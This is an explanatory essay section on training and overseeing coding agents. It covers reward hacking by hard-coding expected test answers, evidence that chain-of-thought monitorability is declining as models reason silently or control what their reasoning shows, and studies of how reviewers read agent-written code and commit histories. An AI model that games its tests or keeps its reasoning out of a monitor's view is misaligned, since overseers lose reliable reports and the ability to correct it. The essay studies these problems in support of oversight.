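If two histories earn the same reward, their relative odds don't change. When the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, and the penalty is very weak, the trained model keeps almost only the histories that pass, in their original proportions. Here is an invented case:

| Way of working | Share before training | Share of these that pass | Share after training |
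|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing the fault | 20% | 90% | 36% |
| Random tweaking | 79% | 40% | 62% |
| Writing the expected answers into the function | 1% | 100% | 2% |

The model now passes nearly every time, but most of its work is still random tweaking. Training removed only the tweaking that failed, so the tweaking that worked by luck remains.

Without the penalty, the formula no longer determines these proportions. If the model can't learn to diagnose or tweak more reliably, it will get the most reward by always hard-coding the expected answers. In the averaging example, a function that returns 4 for the list [2, 4, 6] and 0 for everything else passes both tests.

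The length penalty that can discourage tweaking would also discourage the temporary print statements and explanations a reviewer would most like to see. In the Countdown and maze experiments described earlier, the models' written steps also became less informative or less reliable as their results improved.

### Reasoning that monitors can read

Because agents produce more text than people can read, developers often use another model to monitor an agent's actions, its written reasoning (often called a chain of thought), or both. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

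Written reasoning helps a monitor because it can reveal an agent's intention before the agent acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes it as a unique opportunity for AI safety, though an imperfect one that developers could easily lose. OpenAI's post *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. The paper behind that post, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang et al.), warns that changes in training methods, data or scale might weaken this kind of monitoring.

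There is now good evidence that monitorability is weakening. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are declining. In the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are declining faster than they had expected.

One of these properties is how much a model needs to write down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested managed only 6-minute problems. OpenAI's model card for Astra, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes a related change, a substantial decrease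 in monitorability compared with earlier models.

General progress seems to be part of the cause. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues report that base models that predict text better can also do more without writing out their reasoning, as can models with some newer architectures. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover gathers further evidence linking this ability to better prediction. If the link is causal, any data that improves prediction, including edit traces, could contribute.

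The evidence on a second property, how well models can control what their reasoning shows, is less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were bad at this and got worse with more post-training, which was encouraging for monitoring. The November study found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase such control. Both results may be right for different kinds of training, but developers can no longer safely assume that further training will make reasoning harder to control. Reconstructed histories with invented thoughts are also model-generated data, so a developer who uses them to make a model's work look more orderly could also make its reasoning less dependable.

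Developers may be able to recover some of the lost monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that makes a model's reasoning more informative about its output. The method restored much of the monitorability in models that had lost it and improved it in some that hadn't.

The edits displayed by a model that imitates human editing become less useful for oversight as the model becomes able to find repairs without writing anything. It may still display the print statement, the failed attempt and the correction, because repairs usually look that way in its training data. Displayed edits still have one advantage over displayed reasoning, which is that the file really did change, whatever the cause.

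### Whether readers benefit

Research on people reading model-written code gives some support to both sides. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 university students who had completed one introductory programming course. For each of five problems, the students read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read a function that Code Llama had written for the problem and predicted what it would return. They got all three outputs right for 59 percent of the descriptions but only 32.5 percent of the functions, and did worse when the function had a bug.

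Of the 32 students, 29 gave a wrong answer about the code at least once by repeating the answer they had given for the description. They apparently assumed that the code did what it was meant to do, although the researchers had told them it might not. Only three students said they had made this assumption.

Unfamiliar code was also a problem. Eighteen students encountered Python features they didn't know, and 14 commented on the style. A model trained on students' traces would probably write code closer to what they had learned in class, which might help them follow it but also make them more likely to assume that it works. The experiment can't show which effect is larger, because it included no human-written functions for comparison and the students saw only finished code.

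Splitting a change into parts seems to help people review it. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study by Tao and Kim in which participants answered review questions more accurately when they saw a mixed change as separate groups of related edits.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether such a history also helps later agents. Their tool, RucTangle, splits an agent's large patch into an ordered series of commits and checks that the code still runs after each one. They gave these commits to other agents, which had to repair patches that had broken working tests. The agents also received the result of an automatic search for the commit that introduced the fault. The table shows how often a repair succeeded without breaking anything else:

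| Repairing model | No history | History and search result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 26.9% | 31.3% |
| Nemotron | 30.8% | 36.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 29.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | 48.7% |

The last four models made only 150 attempts per condition, so differences of a few percentage points could easily be due to chance. All six fixed the original failures more often with the history, but most of them also broke other tests more often. For GPT-6-Luna, the share of attempts that broke something new rose from 34.0 to 43.3 percent.

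Much of the benefit may come from the search. Histories from two other tools, without a search result, raised the success rates of the first two models by only 0.5 to 1.9 points. But the search requires small steps that software can run, so this still supports using small steps. When the researchers halved the number of commits by merging them, Nemotron's success rate fell from 34.9 to 31.8 percent, a gap of about one standard error if the attempts are independent.

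RucTangle created these commits after the patch was complete, so nobody had worked in the order they show. A commit history can therefore help a reader find a fault without recording how the code was actually written or imitating how anyone works. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether such histories help human reviewers.

SWE-chat reports that in sessions with Claude Code, users objected to the agent's work after about 46 percent of prompts, or 50 percent counting interruptions. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns. These figures don't show whether users objected after reading the agent's steps or after running the program and seeing it fail.

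Users kept 59 percent of the code the agents wrote overall, and 65 percent in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure could reflect better output or less scrutiny. Commits from those sessions introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code. The higher rate of weaknesses fits better with less scrutiny, although the projects may differ in other ways.

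Falling correction rates will be just as hard to interpret. In *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that is built from SWE-chat sessions and uses a model to play the user, agents that performed better needed fewer corrections. Among real users, corrections could also fall because people have stopped checking the agents' work.

### What a reviewer can rely on

A reviewer can trust some parts of a log more than others, depending on who or what produced them:

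| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Edits recorded by the editor or version control | What changed, and in what order | Why it changed, and whether the change is right |
| Tests run by a system the agent can't alter | Whether that version passes those tests | Everything the tests don't cover |
| Commits arranged afterwards | How the change divides into parts | How the agent really worked |
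| The agent's stated reasons | What might be worth checking | Whether they are true, and whether they caused the edit |

Recorded edits and test results also have limits, as the function with the expected answers written into it shows. But a reviewer can read that function and try it on another list, whereas there is no equally simple way to check a stated reason. Jiang and colleagues recommend that future systems keep recorded explanations distinguishable from observed edits and test results.

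One of their cases shows why. An agent had deleted code that added line breaks to a program's help text, and eight tests failed. RucTangle correctly identified the commit but described the line breaks as redundant in the message it generated. A Qwen agent assigned to the repair found the deleted code and proposed restoring it several times. Each time, it went back to the message and raised the possibility that the tests were wrong instead, until it ran out of steps without changing anything. On a second attempt with the same message, it raised similar doubts but put the code back and ran the tests, and all eight passed.
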